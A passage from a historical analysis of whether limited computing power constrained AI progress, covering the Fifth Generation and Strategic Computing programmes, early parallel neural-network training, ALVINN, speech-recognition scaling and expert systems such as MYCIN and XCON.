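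Backpropagation is scale-dependent too, since its saving over nudging one weight at a time grows with the size of the network.

### Whether anyone would have noticed

Researchers with small machines may fail to recognise a good idea they already have. Byrnes suggests that the Chinchilla correction took until 2022 because the mistake had mattered little until then and finding it required many very large training runs. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) points out that at today's scale even a badly programmed transformer would obviously beat an LSTM. Larger computers make such ideas easier to find as well as more valuable. This supports Moravec's claim that faster machines would have led researchers to the missing methods, but counts against the claim that researchers already had those methods.

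Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, seems to offer evidence that computing power was not the binding constraint. He estimated the compute used to develop 36 innovations behind two recent language models, and concluded that limits on compute alone would probably not slow algorithmic progress dramatically. But the limits he considered are high by historical standards. One of them, the compute used to train GPT-2, is about five million times the training compute at the end of the pre-2010 trend.

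### How far to trust the small-scale figures

The estimate of 3,360 is sensitive to the difference between the two exponents. Changing that difference by 25% in either direction gives a range of 485 to 35,860, even with the measured results at 10¹⁶ FLOP held fixed. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) criticizes the paper for extrapolating across five orders of magnitude and not measuring the gains from better data. Forethought thinks the paper probably understates how much the gains depend on scale. The paper treats networks that use only some of their parts on each word as a constant twofold gain, while other studies found sevenfold and twentyfold gains that grew with compute.

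For old computers, whether Gundlach and colleagues missed large gains at small scale matters more than their extrapolation to 2023. A commenter on Byrnes's essay objected that they had tested six changes when the field had produced more than forty. One of the paper's authors replied that many of the omitted methods fall outside the study period, which ends in 2023. Dwarkesh's 3.7-fold gain from better models over six years is also modest. His 12-fold gain from text is larger than the threefold gain Gundlach and colleagues allowed for data, though he measured test scores instead of loss.

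The best evidence for larger gains on small models comes from a public contest to train a language model with 124 million weights as fast as possible on eight graphics cards. METR (2026) reports that contestants cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes in under two years, a 31-fold speed-up. Part of this came from using the cards more efficiently, which would not help on a different machine. For example, adopting one new software library made training 30% faster. Two analyses that METR cites estimate that the improvement in arithmetic alone has been 1.6 to 1.7 times a year since 2019. Even for this "small" model, the starting run took around 10¹⁹ FLOP, tens of thousands of times the compute at the end of the pre-2010 trend.

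A more serious limit for the history of AI is that the comparison starts in 2012. The baseline LSTM already includes backpropagation and other earlier ideas, and Gundlach and colleagues did not measure how much those ideas helped. Some earlier ideas mattered on any machine because the methods they replaced stopped improving however much compute they got, so no increase in speed could have matched the gain. For example, a single-layer perceptron can never compute "exclusive or", but a network with a hidden layer can.

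### Cheaper image recognition

Later methods helped more with images at modest scale. Gundlach and colleagues cite Hernandez and Brown (2020), who found that the compute needed to match AlexNet's accuracy fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019. Moore's law would give about an 11-fold gain over the same period. Because Hernandez and Brown held accuracy fixed, their result applies to training runs of AlexNet's size or smaller, with no extrapolation to larger ones. Later methods also cut the errors of LeCun's 1989 digit reader by about 60%, and modern chess engines play far better than their predecessors when both run on the same old processors. The small gains that Gundlach and colleagues measured may therefore be specific to language models, or to a period when most of the easy improvements had already been made.

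A 44-fold saving would have made AlexNet's accuracy achievable on some older hardware by cutting the training run from about 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP to a little under 10¹⁶. On the Nvidia card that Steinkraus and colleagues used in 2005, training would have taken about eleven weeks instead of nine years, assuming the newer network ran as efficiently on the card as AlexNet and the training photographs were available. On LeCun's 1989 workstation, it would still have taken more than a thousand years.

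A university group in 2005 could have trained EfficientNet, the 2019 network behind the 44-fold figure, on a single graphics card, but it could not have paid for the kind of automated search that led to the design. That search trained many candidate designs and kept the best. *Training cluster size* estimates that a similar search in 2016 used 2.2 × 10²¹ FLOP, more than 5,000 times the roughly 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP used to train AlexNet.

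## The Fifth Generation and Strategic Computing programmes

In the 1980s, when most AI researchers were working at about 1 MIPS, the governments of Japan and the United States set out to build them much faster machines. Japan's Fifth Generation project ran from 1982 to 1993 and America's Strategic Computing programme from 1983 to 1993. Neither produced the intelligent machines its backers had hoped for, and the two are now the standard examples of spending heavily on computers without getting AI. How strongly they suggest that computing power was not the binding constraint depends on how much useful computing the money bought and how long researchers had it.

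### Japan's bet on logic

*Fifth Generation Computer System (FGCS) summary* (Kahaner, 1993) reproduces an account of the project by Koichi Furukawa, one of its research directors. Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) wanted to move from catching up with foreign computer makers to leading them. Its planning committees met well over a hundred times between 1979 and 1981. They discussed several kinds of machine, including supercomputers for scientific arithmetic, and chose one that would reason from stored knowledge. The target was a prototype with a thousand processors that could make 100 million to a billion logical inferences per second.

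MITI set up the Institute for New Generation Computer Technology (ICOT) to carry out the Fifth Generation project. The project cost 54.15 billion yen, or about $417 million, and employed around 100 young engineers, according to *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993).

ICOT based everything on logic programming. The programmer writes facts and rules, and the computer searches for a chain of them that answers a question. Suppose a program contains the facts that Ann is a parent of Ben and Ben is a parent of Carl, and the rule that X is a grandparent of Z if X is a parent of some Y and Y is a parent of Z. To determine whether Ann is Carl's grandparent, the computer matches the question to the rule, which leaves two smaller questions, and matches each of those to a fact. Each match is one logical inference, so this answer takes three. At 100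 million logical inferences per second (100 MLIPS), a computer could answer about 33 million such questions per second.

Logic seemed to suit parallel computing as well as representing knowledge, because different processors can work on different questions at the same time. But Prolog, the main logic programming language, tries one rule at a time and goes back to try another if it fails. Furukawa calls its lack of concurrency a serious problem. ICOT replaced Prolog with KL1, which used what *Fifty Years of Prolog and Beyond* (2022) calls committed choice. Each rule begins with a test, and the computer commits to the first rule whose test succeeds. This makes parallel programs easier to run, but programmers who want the computer to explore the other rules have to write that search themselves.

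### What ICOT built

By 1992 ICOT had five designs for a parallel inference machine (PIM). The processor counts and cycle times below come from *Outline of 5 modules of PIM*, and some of the cycle times are design figures. The last column is the number of processors multiplied by the cycles each completes per second.

| Machine | Processors, at most | Cycle time (billionths of a second) | Total cycles per second |
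|---|---|---|---|
| PIM/p | 512 | 60 | 8.5 × 10⁹ |
| PIM/c | 256 | 50 | 5.1 × 10⁹ |
| PIM/m | 256 | 65 | 3.9 × 10⁹ |
| PIM/k | 16 | 100 | 0.16 × 10⁹ |
| PIM/i | 16 | 100 | 0.16 × 10⁹ |

No single machine had the planned thousand processors, though the three largest could have 1,024 between them. The computer scientist Sten-Åke Tärnlund, who assessed the project at its end, put the speed of a PIM at about 100 MLIPS, the bottom of the target range. In *FGCS Project Evaluation Report*, he considered this a brilliant result but warned that "these LIPS may not quite be the original LIPS". One likely reason is that a step in KL1 is simpler than one in Prolog, because the computer doesn't have to keep a record of the rules it has yet to try.

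ICOT's *Overview of The Fifth Generation Computer Systems Project* lists a theorem prover, a legal reasoning system, a program that generated other programs, and databases of biological information. ICOT's parallel machines ran such programs dozens to hundreds of times faster than a single processor. This speedup was hard to achieve because programs that reason with symbols are difficult to divide among processors.

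Faster processors add little depth to this kind of search, as Lenat and Feigenbaum pointed out about chess. Somebody also had to encode the law before a computer could reason about it, and faster processors did not relieve that knowledge-acquisition bottleneck.

### The inference machines in modern terms

A PIM running at 100 MLIPS spent roughly 40 to 85 cycles on each inference, depending on the model. Converting inferences into neural-network arithmetic requires guessing how many cycles each operation would have taken. The table gives three guesses for PIM/p, the largest machine, on the assumption that all 512 processors could have shared the work perfectly. It applies them to the 1989 digit reader (6.4 × 10¹⁰ FLOP), the record digit perceptron of 2010 (6 × 10¹⁵) and AlexNet (4.1 × 10¹⁷).

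| Assumption | Operations per second | 1989 digit reader | 2010 digit perceptron | AlexNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One operation per cycle | 8.5 × 10⁹ | 8 seconds | 8 days | 18 months |
| One per ten cycles | 8.5 × 10⁸ | 75 seconds | 12 weeks | 15 years |
| One per logical inference | 10⁸ | 11 minutes | 2 years | 130 years |

The first row is too generous, since ICOT designed the processors to match symbols. The middle row is roughly the rate at which Karpathy's laptop retrained the digit reader in 2022. PIM/p also had about as much memory as a laptop, with 16 GB in its largest configuration. Even at one operation per cycle, it would have run at less than a hundredth of the peak speed of one of the graphics cards that trained AlexNet.

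Moravec estimated that matching a human brain takes 100 million MIPS. PIM/p could supply at most about 8,500 MIPS, if every processor completed an instruction in every cycle. Someone who accepted Moravec's figures would not have expected human-level AI from ICOT, but might have expected ICOT to do better than laboratories with a few MIPS.

A programme's budget is a poor guide to the computing power its researchers receive. At Moravec's 1990 price of $1,000 for a 1 MIPS personal computer, ICOT's $417 million would have bought about 4 × 10¹¹ instructions per second, while all five PIMs together completed about 1.8 × 10¹⁰ cycles per second. The comparison is unfair to ICOT, because its budget also paid for people and research, and 417,000 unconnected personal computers would have been nearly useless.

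ICOT also finished its large machines late in the project, after about ten years, and the research phase ended in March 1993. If faster computers help mainly by letting people try more ideas, the researchers had little time to benefit from them.

### Parallel computing or artificial intelligence?

People who worked on the Fifth Generation project reject the charge that it failed to produce AI, saying this was not its goal. Kazunori Ueda, who designed the language on which KL1 was based, describes the technical goal in *Logic/Constraint Programming and Concurrency* (2018) as parallel inference, a systematic way to process knowledge on parallel computers. *Biography Summary*, an account of Furukawa's career, gives a similar aim and says that the project "finished successfully". *Fifty Years of Prolog and Beyond* credits the project with results in parallel databases and theorem proving, and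 with training a generation of Japanese researchers.

Furukawa's summary of the plan supports them up to a point, because it gives numerical targets only for processors and inferences per second. But the plan presented in 1981 also set goals for machine translation and for understanding speech and images, and ICOT's leaders kept encouraging these hopes. In 1987 its director, Kazuhiro Fuchi, told a conference on machine translation that the project was developing the basic technology for future translation systems. In *The FGCS Project and Machine Translation Systems*, Fuchi (1987) called logic programming extremely well suited to processing human language. The project can fairly be judged against those hopes, but it was never a direct attempt to find out what AI could do with more computing power.

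The special hardware did not last. *Inconsistency Robustness in Logic Programs* (2009) attributes the failure of MITI's strategy to Japanese companies' refusal to turn ICOT's machines into products. Much of ICOT's software ran properly only on those machines, so in 1993 ICOT began a two-year project to move KL1 to ordinary Unix computers. A PIM processor ran at 10 to 20 MHz, while the server processor on which LeCun's group trained LeNet-5 in 1998 ran at 200 MHz. By 2005 Steinkraus and colleagues had a 3 GHz Pentium 4, which completed about three-quarters as many cycles per second as all 256 processors of PIM/m combined. Tärnlund had concluded that ICOT could justify either building its own hardware or buying more of it on the market. That seems right for research on parallel computers, but for AI, buying standard machines would have let researchers benefit from each new generation of processors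 without designing their own.

### A billion dollars for machine intelligence

The American programme aimed at AI more directly. In October 1983 the Defense Department's research agency, by then renamed DARPA, published *Strategic Computing*, a plan to create a new generation of "machine intelligence technology" by combining advances in chips, computer design and AI. The fullest account of what followed is Roland and Shiman's *Strategic Computing* (2002), a history that DARPA commissioned and then stopped funding. Roland and Shiman put total spending at $1,000,417,776.

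Robert Kahn, who conceived the programme, wanted to improve the technology and see what became possible. DARPA's director, Robert Cooper, insisted on military applications that he could sell to Congress and that would drive the research. The plan therefore included a driverless vehicle for the Army, an assistant for Air Force pilots and a battle-management system for the Navy. The planners believed these systems needed far more computing power. They estimated that the vehicle's vision system would require 10 to 100 billion instructions per second, when ordinary computers ran 30 to 40 million.

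Much of the billion dollars did not reach AI researchers as computing power. After budget cuts in 1986, DARPA had $102.3 million for Strategic Computing in 1987. About a fifth of this, $20.7 million, went to the programme to develop parallel computers, which mainly designed machines and built prototypes. DARPA also sharply reduced the number of prototypes it bought for other researchers, which slowed the development of software for the machines.

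### The vehicle, the pilot and the fleet

The aerospace company Martin Marietta built the Autonomous Land Vehicle, which had eight wheels and was about the size of a delivery van. In May 1985 it followed a road for 1,016 metres in 1,060 seconds, or about 3.5 km/h. An image processor handled the pictures from its video camera, and circuit boards that were essentially personal computers did the navigation. In the summer of 1987 it crossed open country on a route it planned itself. By that November it averaged 14 km/h on the road and could steer around plastic rubbish bins at up to 8 km/h.

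Its vision system remained unreliable. Shadows, patches of new asphalt, low sun and dirt on the road all caused errors. The University of Maryland supplied a series of road-following methods. The first sometimes represented the road as folding back under itself, the second worked only on flat ground, and the third failed on curves. A fourth handled curves but ran too slowly on the vehicle's computers, so the engineers postponed it.

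In that last case, the method clearly needed a faster computer. The vehicle did not get a Warp, one of the programme's parallel machines, until the summer of 1987. In November a review panel criticised the project for concentrating on public demonstrations, and DARPA cancelled it the following April. The first phase had cost over $13 million. The Army had shown little interest, and one officer complained that a huge, slow, white vehicle would make an easy target.

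Carnegie Mellon University continued with its own Navlab vehicles. The second, built in the early 1990s, reached 62 miles per hour on the highway using neural networks, which Strategic Computing had discounted. A notebook computer controlled the third, a Honda Accord. The notebook was probably much faster than the boards in the 1985 vehicle, and a highway is easier than open country, so these results do not show how much of the improvement came from the new method and how much from faster hardware. They do show that steering a car along a road did not require the enormous computer that planners had specified in 1983.

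The Pilot's Associate was to combine five expert systems that would plan the mission, monitor the aircraft, assess threats, suggest tactics and communicate with the pilot. DARPA chose two teams in 1986, giving $13.2 million to one led by Lockheed and $8.8 million to one led by McDonnell. The teams produced some useful components, but the programme ended before it had a complete assistant.

The Navy's battle-management work was more successful. In 1986 the Pacific Fleet's headquarters began testing an expert system that tracked which ships were ready for duty and helped assign them. By 1987 it could do in 90 minutes work that took the staff 15 hours. A second system went to sea on the aircraft carrier *Carl Vinson* and proved useful, although it was too slow to work in real time. Its developers had no security clearance, so they built and tested it with invented data.

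Roland and Shiman also mention DART, a later program for planning military transport. People involved said its contribution to the 1991 Gulf War repaid everything Strategic Computing had spent on AI. The successful systems all dealt with narrow planning problems for which the armed forces could supply the facts and rules. None needed a billion-dollar advance in computing or came close to general machine intelligence.

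### Slow machines or weak methods

The programmes suggest that AI methods could not make use of the money and machines that became available. Roland and Shiman conclude that AI could not exploit the powerful computers that Strategic Computing developed. They judge that computer vision benefited least from the increase in computing power. Computers could process the images, but nobody had an algorithm that could reliably interpret them.

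Jack Schwartz, a mathematician who ran DARPA's computing office from 1987 to 1989, came to a similar conclusion while the work was still going on. He agreed that computers were too slow for AI but thought the lack of basic ideas was the bigger problem, because the existing methods did not scale up. He argued that more money would not help, any more than extra oarsmen would help a galley row to the moon. Under him, the office's budget for AI and robotics fell from $47 million in 1987 to less than $31 million in 1989, while parallel computers became its priority. AI could hardly have benefited much from those computers while DARPA was cutting funding for the researchers who might have used them.

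Speech recognition met its targets, but vision did not. The speech researchers used statistical models that estimated from recordings which sounds and words were likely to follow one another. In 1986 Carnegie Mellon demonstrated a system that recognised 250 words of continuous speech from any speaker, and by 1987 it had one that recognised 1,000 words with 95% accuracy. By the end of the programme, researchers had reached the original goal of 10,000 words. Roland and Shiman attribute this partly to faster computers and partly to better ideas from linguistics. Both fields belonged to the same programme, so a general shortage of computing power does not explain their different results. The speech researchers' method improved with more data and computation, while vision researchers were still writing separate rules for flat and hilly roads.

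Neither programme tested what learning methods could do with the most computing power its budget could buy. ICOT built its machines for logical inference, and DARPA's applications ran mostly on standard equipment until near the end. The strongest evidence that computing power was not the constraint therefore covers only the methods the two programmes backed. Logic programs and hand-written vision rules did not become intelligent when they ran a hundred times faster, so more compute alone was not enough for those methods.

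The same machines may have been a missed opportunity for neural networks. On the middle assumption in the table, PIM/p could have trained the perceptron that set the 2010 digit-recognition record in about twelve weeks. Its users would have needed to know which network to train and how to deform the images, and they would have had to program a machine designed for logic to do arithmetic. By 1992, the Japanese government had paid for enough computing power to get this result eighteen years early, but it used the machines for logical inference.

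## Massively parallel machines and the neural networks run on them

While ICOT used its parallel machines for logic, several American laboratories ran neural networks on theirs. The Strategic Computing programme had paid for some of these machines. The best known was the Connection Machine, which Danny Hillis designed for AI at M.I.T. in the early 1980s and which his company, Thinking Machines, built and sold. He wanted to store common-sense knowledge as a web of linked concepts and give each concept its own small processor, so that a search could spread through the whole web at once.

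The second model, the CM-2, had up to 65,536 processors. Each worked on one bit at a time, and every group of 32 shared a chip for floating-point arithmetic. All the processors carried out the same instruction at the same time on different data. Stanfill (1987) wrote in a Thinking Machines report, *Communications Architecture in the Connection Machine System*, that communication becomes "the dominant problem" in such a computer because processors must communicate to cooperate.

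### The machines that AI laboratories barely used

Moravec told Hanson that a handful of AI laboratories, including SRI in California, had CM-2s with 4,096 processors and that they got very little use. His own robot-mapping program never exceeded about 40 MIPS on a CM-2. Lack of expert help is an unlikely explanation, because he was on sabbatical at Thinking Machines itself at the time. The program kept sensor readings on one grid and the map on another, and each time it realigned the two, which it did repeatedly, data had to travel between processors that were far apart. Two workstations like the 20-MIPS one on his desk would have been as fast, cheaper and much easier to program.

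Moravec thought the CM-2 was very good at problems where each point on a grid needs only its neighbours' values. The CM-5, which linked ordinary workstation processors through a more flexible network, would have suited AI better. But the smallest CM-5 cost a few million dollars, more than any AI project he knew of could afford. Thinking Machines, which made both computers, filed for bankruptcy in 1994.

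He had seen the same thing happen to robotics groups that built their own computers for vision. The hardware and compilers took about five years to become usable, and by then a general-purpose computer offered the same power for less money. If his account is typical, AI laboratories with a CM-2 had only slightly more usable computing power than those without one, so their failure to make more progress is weak evidence about what more compute would have done.

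### Dividing a network among processors

Neural networks suited these machines better than Moravec's map did. As with AlexNet on a supercomputer, programmers could either split the network across processors or give each processor a full copy and its own examples. Full copies need less communication if the processors add up their weight changes only occasionally, but then the weights change less often.

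*Network learning on the connection machine* (Blelloch and Rosenberg, 1987) describes the first program to run backpropagation on a machine with as many small processors as the Connection Machine. Blelloch and Rosenberg tested it on NETtalk, a network that learns to pronounce English text, introduced in *Parallel Networks that Learn to Pronounce English Text* (Sejnowski and Rosenberg, 1987). They gave each of NETtalk's 13,826 weights its own processor, which would have left most of a full-sized machine idle. They found that communication between processors limited the program's speed more than the processors themselves did.

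Researchers usually measured speed in connections per second, where one connection is the forward and backward pass for one weight and one example. Most of these figures come from *An Implementation of Back-Propagation Learning on GF11, a Large SIMD Parallel Computer* (Witbrock and Zagha, 1989).

| Computer | Processors in use | Million connections per second |
|---|---|---|
| Vax 780 | 1 | 0.027 |
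| Ridge 32, used for the original NETtalk | 1 | 0.05 |
| First Connection Machine, on NETtalk | 16,384 | 2.6 |
| Cray-2 supercomputer | – | 7 |
| First Connection Machine, on a larger network | 65,536 | 13 |
| Warp | 10 | 17 |
| CM-2, extrapolated from a smaller machine | 65,536 | 40 |
| IBM GF11 | 356 | 901 |

Companies such as TRW and SAIC also sold computers made for neural networks, which ran at roughly 5 to 10 million connections per second.

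Warp, designed at Carnegie Mellon, beat the first Connection Machine even though it had only ten processors, each capable of 10 million FLOP/s. It cost about $350,000. In *Neural Network Simulation at Warp Speed*, Pomerleau, Gusciora and colleagues (1988) first divided the network among the processors, then switched to dividing the examples. Warp ran NETtalk at 17 million connections per second. Each connection needs about 4.2 operations, so this was about 70% of Warp's peak speed.

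The CM-2 figure comes from *An Efficient Implementation of the Back-propagation Algorithm on the Connection Machine CM-2*, by Zhang, Mckenna and colleagues at Thinking Machines. They arranged the network so that processors mostly passed numbers to their immediate neighbours, and communication then took only about a third of the time. On a machine with 4,096 processors, the size Moravec used, they measured 2.5 million connections per second. At six operations per connection, that is about 15 million FLOP/s, or 60 times the useful speed of the workstation on which LeCun's group trained its 1989 digit reader. Witbrock and Zagha estimated that a later program by Alexander Singer ran about ten times faster than theirs on the CM-2, so the useful power of one of these computers could depend heavily on its software.

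Zhang and colleagues used this speed for a modest task. Their network learned 64 characters of 16 by 16 pixels in about eleven minutes and could then clean up most copies in which 30% of the pixels were random.

### The fastest machine

The GF11 was an experimental IBM supercomputer with 566 processors and a designed peak of 11.4 × 10⁹ FLOP/s. Michael Witbrock had been training networks to recognise spoken digits on a Convex C-1, where a typical run took a week. He and Marco Zagha hoped that a machine several orders of magnitude faster would let them attempt continuous speech. In August 1989 only 356 processors could work together without errors, and the disks did not work. Their program reached 3.8 × 10⁹ FLOP/s, a third of the designed peak.

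Even that figure makes the GF11 look faster at learning than it was. Its program changed the weights only once per pass through NETtalk's 12,022 examples, so ten passes gave only ten corrections. A program that changes the weights after every example can learn the task in ten passes, making some 120,000 small corrections. Witbrock and Zagha estimated that changing the weights after every 512 examples, one for each of 512 processors, would cut the GF11's speed to about 180 million connections per second. They warned that the GF11 might take longer to learn NETtalk than a nominally slower machine.

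NETtalk was also small enough to train without such a machine. Ten training passes took about nine hours on the Ridge 32. At 901 million connections per second, the GF11 could in principle have done the arithmetic for the perceptron that set a digit-recognition record in 2010 in about two weeks. But each processor had to hold the whole network, which limited the network to about 170,000 weights, and that perceptron had 12 million. The GF11 had enough memory in total, but using it would have meant splitting the network across processors, which would have had to communicate far more.

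### ALVINN needs less and less computing

In early 1988, Pomerleau and colleagues were using Warp to train a network with 105,084 weights to find the road in simulated pictures. Forty passes through about 50,000 pictures took three and a half hours. At the speed of the Ridge 32, the same run would have taken seven weeks. Few people would have tried many variations at that pace, so in this case a faster computer clearly let researchers try more.

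Dean Pomerleau's next network, ALVINN, steered Carnegie Mellon's Navlab van directly. It took in a small camera picture and readings from a laser rangefinder, and its output units represented different steering directions. Pomerleau reports in *ALVINN* that after half an hour of training on simulated roads, the network drove 400 metres through a wooded part of the campus at half a metre per second. The university's vision groups had needed many months of programming and tuning to get similar results, though their program, running on Warp, drove twice as fast. ALVINN used Warp only for training and drove with an ordinary Sun computer.

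Pomerleau then stopped using Warp for training too. The simulated pictures took six hours to generate and often differed from real roads. In Pomerleau's *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*, a person drives the van at about 4 miles per hour while the network learns to copy the steering. A careful driver never has to steer back to the middle of the road, so the network gets no examples of doing so. The program therefore shifts each picture sideways to make 14 more, as if the van had strayed, and calculates the right steering for each. It also keeps a varied stock of 200 pictures so that the network does not forget how to steer through bends during a long straight stretch.

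| Version | Weights | Pictures × passes | Training time | Top speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road finder, early 1988 | 105,084 | 50,000 × 40, simulated | 3.5 hours on Warp | – |
| First ALVINN | About 36,700 | 1,200 × 40, simulated | 30 to 45 minutes on Warp | 0.5 m/s, later 1.8 m/s |
| Later ALVINN | About 5,000 | 200 × 50, real, with replacements | 5 minutes on a Sun-4 | 8.9 m/s |

Multiplying weights by pictures and passes gives about 2 × 10¹¹ connections for the first row and 5 × 10⁷ for the last, so the computation needed for training fell by a factor of about 4,000. The van drove at 20 miles per hour, which was as fast as its engine allowed and more than twice as fast as any other sensor-based system had driven it.

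The comparison is a little unfair to the early network, which reported the position of the road instead of a steering direction. Each later network also learned only one kind of road and drove for at most half a mile. In Germany, Ernst Dickmanns had already reached 60 miles per hour on the autobahn with a hand-written program that tracked features such as painted lines. Still, better data improved ALVINN more than a supercomputer had. Warp mainly helped by letting Pomerleau find out early, and overnight, that a network could learn to steer at all.

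### Berkeley's speech machines

Speech researchers kept needing more computation. At the International Computer Science Institute (ICSI) in Berkeley, Nelson Morgan's group built its own hardware for training speech networks, first arrays of signal-processing chips and then a custom processor. Robinson and colleagues still used an array of 28 signal-processing chips, each with a peak of 33 million FLOP/s, to train recurrent networks, which feed some of their output back in as input. The array's memory limited these networks to 256 feedback units.

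On the newer hardware, the group trained its largest speech network at about 550 million weight updates per second. The graphics card that trained the record-setting digit perceptron in 2010 ran at about 2.4 billion. ICSI had nearly a quarter of that speed more than ten years earlier and, unlike the GF11's owners, used it on a large, practical task.

Ellis and Morgan studied how the error rate depended on training time, network size and the amount of data. Their network took in nine successive slices of sound, passed them through one hidden layer and gave a probability for each of 54 speech sounds in the middle slice. A separate program then searched for the most likely sequence of words. Across the sixteen combinations of network size and amount of data, the compute for a single pass through the data varied 64-fold, and word error rates ranged from 32% to 44%.

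Slides by Ellis (1998), in *Broadcast News*, extend the trend to 8,000 hidden units, with a different description of the sound:

| Hidden units | Hours of speech | Training time | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 37 | 4 days | 38.6% |
| 4,000 | 74 | 7 days | 35.3% |
| 8,000 | 142 | 21 days | 31.6% |

From the first row to the last, compute per pass grew about 15-fold and errors fell by 18%. If the error follows a power law, so that each doubling of compute removes the same percentage of the remaining errors, then

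error ∝ compute^(ln(31.6/38.6) ÷ ln 15) ≈ compute^−0.07.

Together with the sixteen earlier networks, these three points show that a plain network improved steadily with scale on a difficult task. Three points are too few to establish a law, and better training labels account for some of the last improvement. Still, Ellis and Morgan had much of the evidence for a scaling law about twenty years before researchers used such laws to plan language models.

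### Why nobody raced to build larger ones

Errors fell reliably but slowly as compute increased. At an exponent of −0.07, halving them takes more than 10,000 times as much compute, or nearly three decades of Moore's law.

Speech researchers could reduce errors with less additional computation than larger networks required. With 2,000 hidden units and 37 hours of speech, Robinson and colleagues got error rates of 36.7%, 39.4% and 44.4% from three ways of describing the same sound. Averaging in another network's output removed about 8% of the errors each time, for up to four networks. Doubling the hidden units to 4,000 removed 9% but took four times the compute per pass. Network design also mattered. Recurrent networks with about 80,000 weights each had an error rate of 27.2% on their own, compared with 29.7% for the perceptron with 8,000 hidden units and 2.5 million weights, although the perceptron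 received only the lower half of the frequency range.

The supply of transcribed speech was another limit. The 142 hours were all the speech in the official training set, and they gave the largest network about 13 examples per weight. This was half the ratio that Ellis and Morgan had found best for a fixed training time. A larger network would have had even fewer examples per weight unless somebody transcribed more broadcasts.

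Judging by the error rates, much larger networks would make somewhat fewer mistakes in transcribing the news. Nothing in those rates suggested that the networks would also gain new abilities, which might have justified a bigger budget. Extending the trend to a thousand times the computing power ICSI had in 1998 is a guess, but it implies about 40% fewer errors, provided that the group also had around 4,500 hours of transcribed speech to train on.

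## Expert systems and the cost of entering knowledge by hand

Speech researchers needed people to transcribe recordings before their networks could learn from them. Expert systems required more human work, because people had to write every rule the program would use. Running the rules took little computing by comparison, so expert systems are a good place to look for a constraint that faster machines could not remove.

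### How MYCIN reached a conclusion

Edward Shortliffe and infectious-disease doctors at Stanford built MYCIN in the 1970s to recommend drugs for blood infections and, later, meningitis. *The Art of Artificial Intelligence* (Feigenbaum, 1977) includes some of its rules. The first two rules below are shortened versions of real ones, and the third is invented to complete the example. "Gram-negative" is a result of a standard staining test.

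| Rule | If | Then | Certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85 | The sample is blood, the organism is gram-negative and rod-shaped, and the patient's defences are weak | The organism is *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* | 0.6 |
| 37 | The organism is gram-negative, rod-shaped and able to live with or without oxygen, and the patient caught it outside hospital | The organism is *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* | 0.1 |
| Invented | The patient is having chemotherapy | The patient's defences are weak | 0.9 |

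Suppose a chemotherapy patient arrives from home with a fever, and the laboratory finds gram-negative rods in the blood. MYCIN starts from the question of which organism this is and looks for rules that could answer it. For rule 85, it asks the doctor about the sample, the stain and the shape. It then looks for a rule about the patient's defences, finds the invented one and asks about chemotherapy. To get the certainty of the conclusion, it multiplies the certainty of the weakest condition by that of the rule:

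0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54.

Rule 37 also applies and removes a tenth of the remaining doubt:

0.54 + 0.1 × (1 − 0.54) ≈ 0.59.

Rule 37 has a second conclusion, with a certainty of 0.8, that the organism belongs to another family of bacteria. MYCIN keeps both possibilities and looks for drugs that cover them. When the program asks a question, the doctor can type "why" to see the rule it is trying to apply.

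The program compares facts with the conditions in its rules. With 500 rules of four conditions each, it makes 2,000 comparisons. If each takes a thousand instructions, a 1-MIPS computer needs two seconds. People have to get rule 85 from a specialist, agree on its certainty factor of 0.6 and check the result against real patients.

Entering knowledge by hand was quick when the field was small and the expert cooperative. Feigenbaum describes one such case, PUFF, a program that diagnosed lung disease. His group reused the general-purpose part of MYCIN without its infection rules. They then worked through 100 cases with one specialist and extracted 55 rules in under 50 hours of the specialist's time, or a little less than an hour per rule. On 150 new cases, the program agreed with the specialist roughly 90% to 100% of the time, depending on the disease and on how close a match counted as agreement.

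### MYCIN against the doctors

Yu, Fagan and colleagues (1979), in *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*, tested the program on ten difficult cases of meningitis. Each case received a prescription from MYCIN, one from each of eight people at Stanford, and one from the doctors who had originally treated the patient. Eight outside specialists then judged all 100 prescriptions without knowing who had written them, or that one prescriber was a computer program.

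| Prescriber | Ratings of "acceptable" | Cases where most judges accepted the treatment | Cases where the treatment missed a treatable organism |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 65% | 7 of 10 | 0 |
| Best-rated faculty specialist | 62.5% | 5 | 1 |
| Average of five faculty specialists | 55.5% | 4.4 | 0.4 |
| Treatment the patients actually received | 57.5% | 7 | 0 |
| Resident | 45% | 3 | 1 |
| Medical student | 30% | 1 | 3 |

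MYCIN beat the best specialist by only two ratings out of 80, on just ten patients, so the test shows that it was about as good as the specialists at this task. It worked from written summaries that people had prepared. In the three cases where it did not persuade most of the judges, it had prescribed penicillin alone, and many of them wanted a different drug or a combination. A faster computer could not have settled that medical disagreement. Yu and colleagues credit the program's success largely to its detailed and up-to-date rules.

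### The growth of XCON

The most successful commercial expert system, R1, configured computers for Digital Equipment Corporation. Digital's customers could choose among hundreds of components, so someone had to check that each order was complete and work out where everything would go. After Digital failed to automate this with conventional programs, John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University wrote R1, a rule-based program that Digital later renamed XCON.

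McDermott describes in *The Formative Years* how the program grew. A first version with about 250 rules took three person-months and handled simple orders by April 1979. McDermott then gave the program harder orders and showed the results to Digital's experts, who pointed out mistakes. Each conversation led to several new rules, mostly for situations the experts had not mentioned before. By September the program had 750 rules, with twice as many for special cases as for the basic task.

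In a formal test on 50 recent orders, R1 made 12 mistakes, all easy to fix. Ten of them concerned details finer than those human configurers worked out. According to Middlesex University's *Configuration with R1/XCon*, a page of lecture notes, R1 had processed 80,000 orders by 1986 with 95% to 98% accuracy and saved Digital an estimated $25 million a year. The notes give no basis for that estimate.

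McDermott (1980), in *R1*, considered such a program quite easy to refine and extend. But Digital kept changing its products, so the rules had to change too. *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway and colleagues, 1987) reports that XCON had reached 6,200 rules after seven years and that about half of them changed every year. XCON performed satisfactorily but was getting harder to change, and Digital was developing a new rule language to make its successor easier to maintain.

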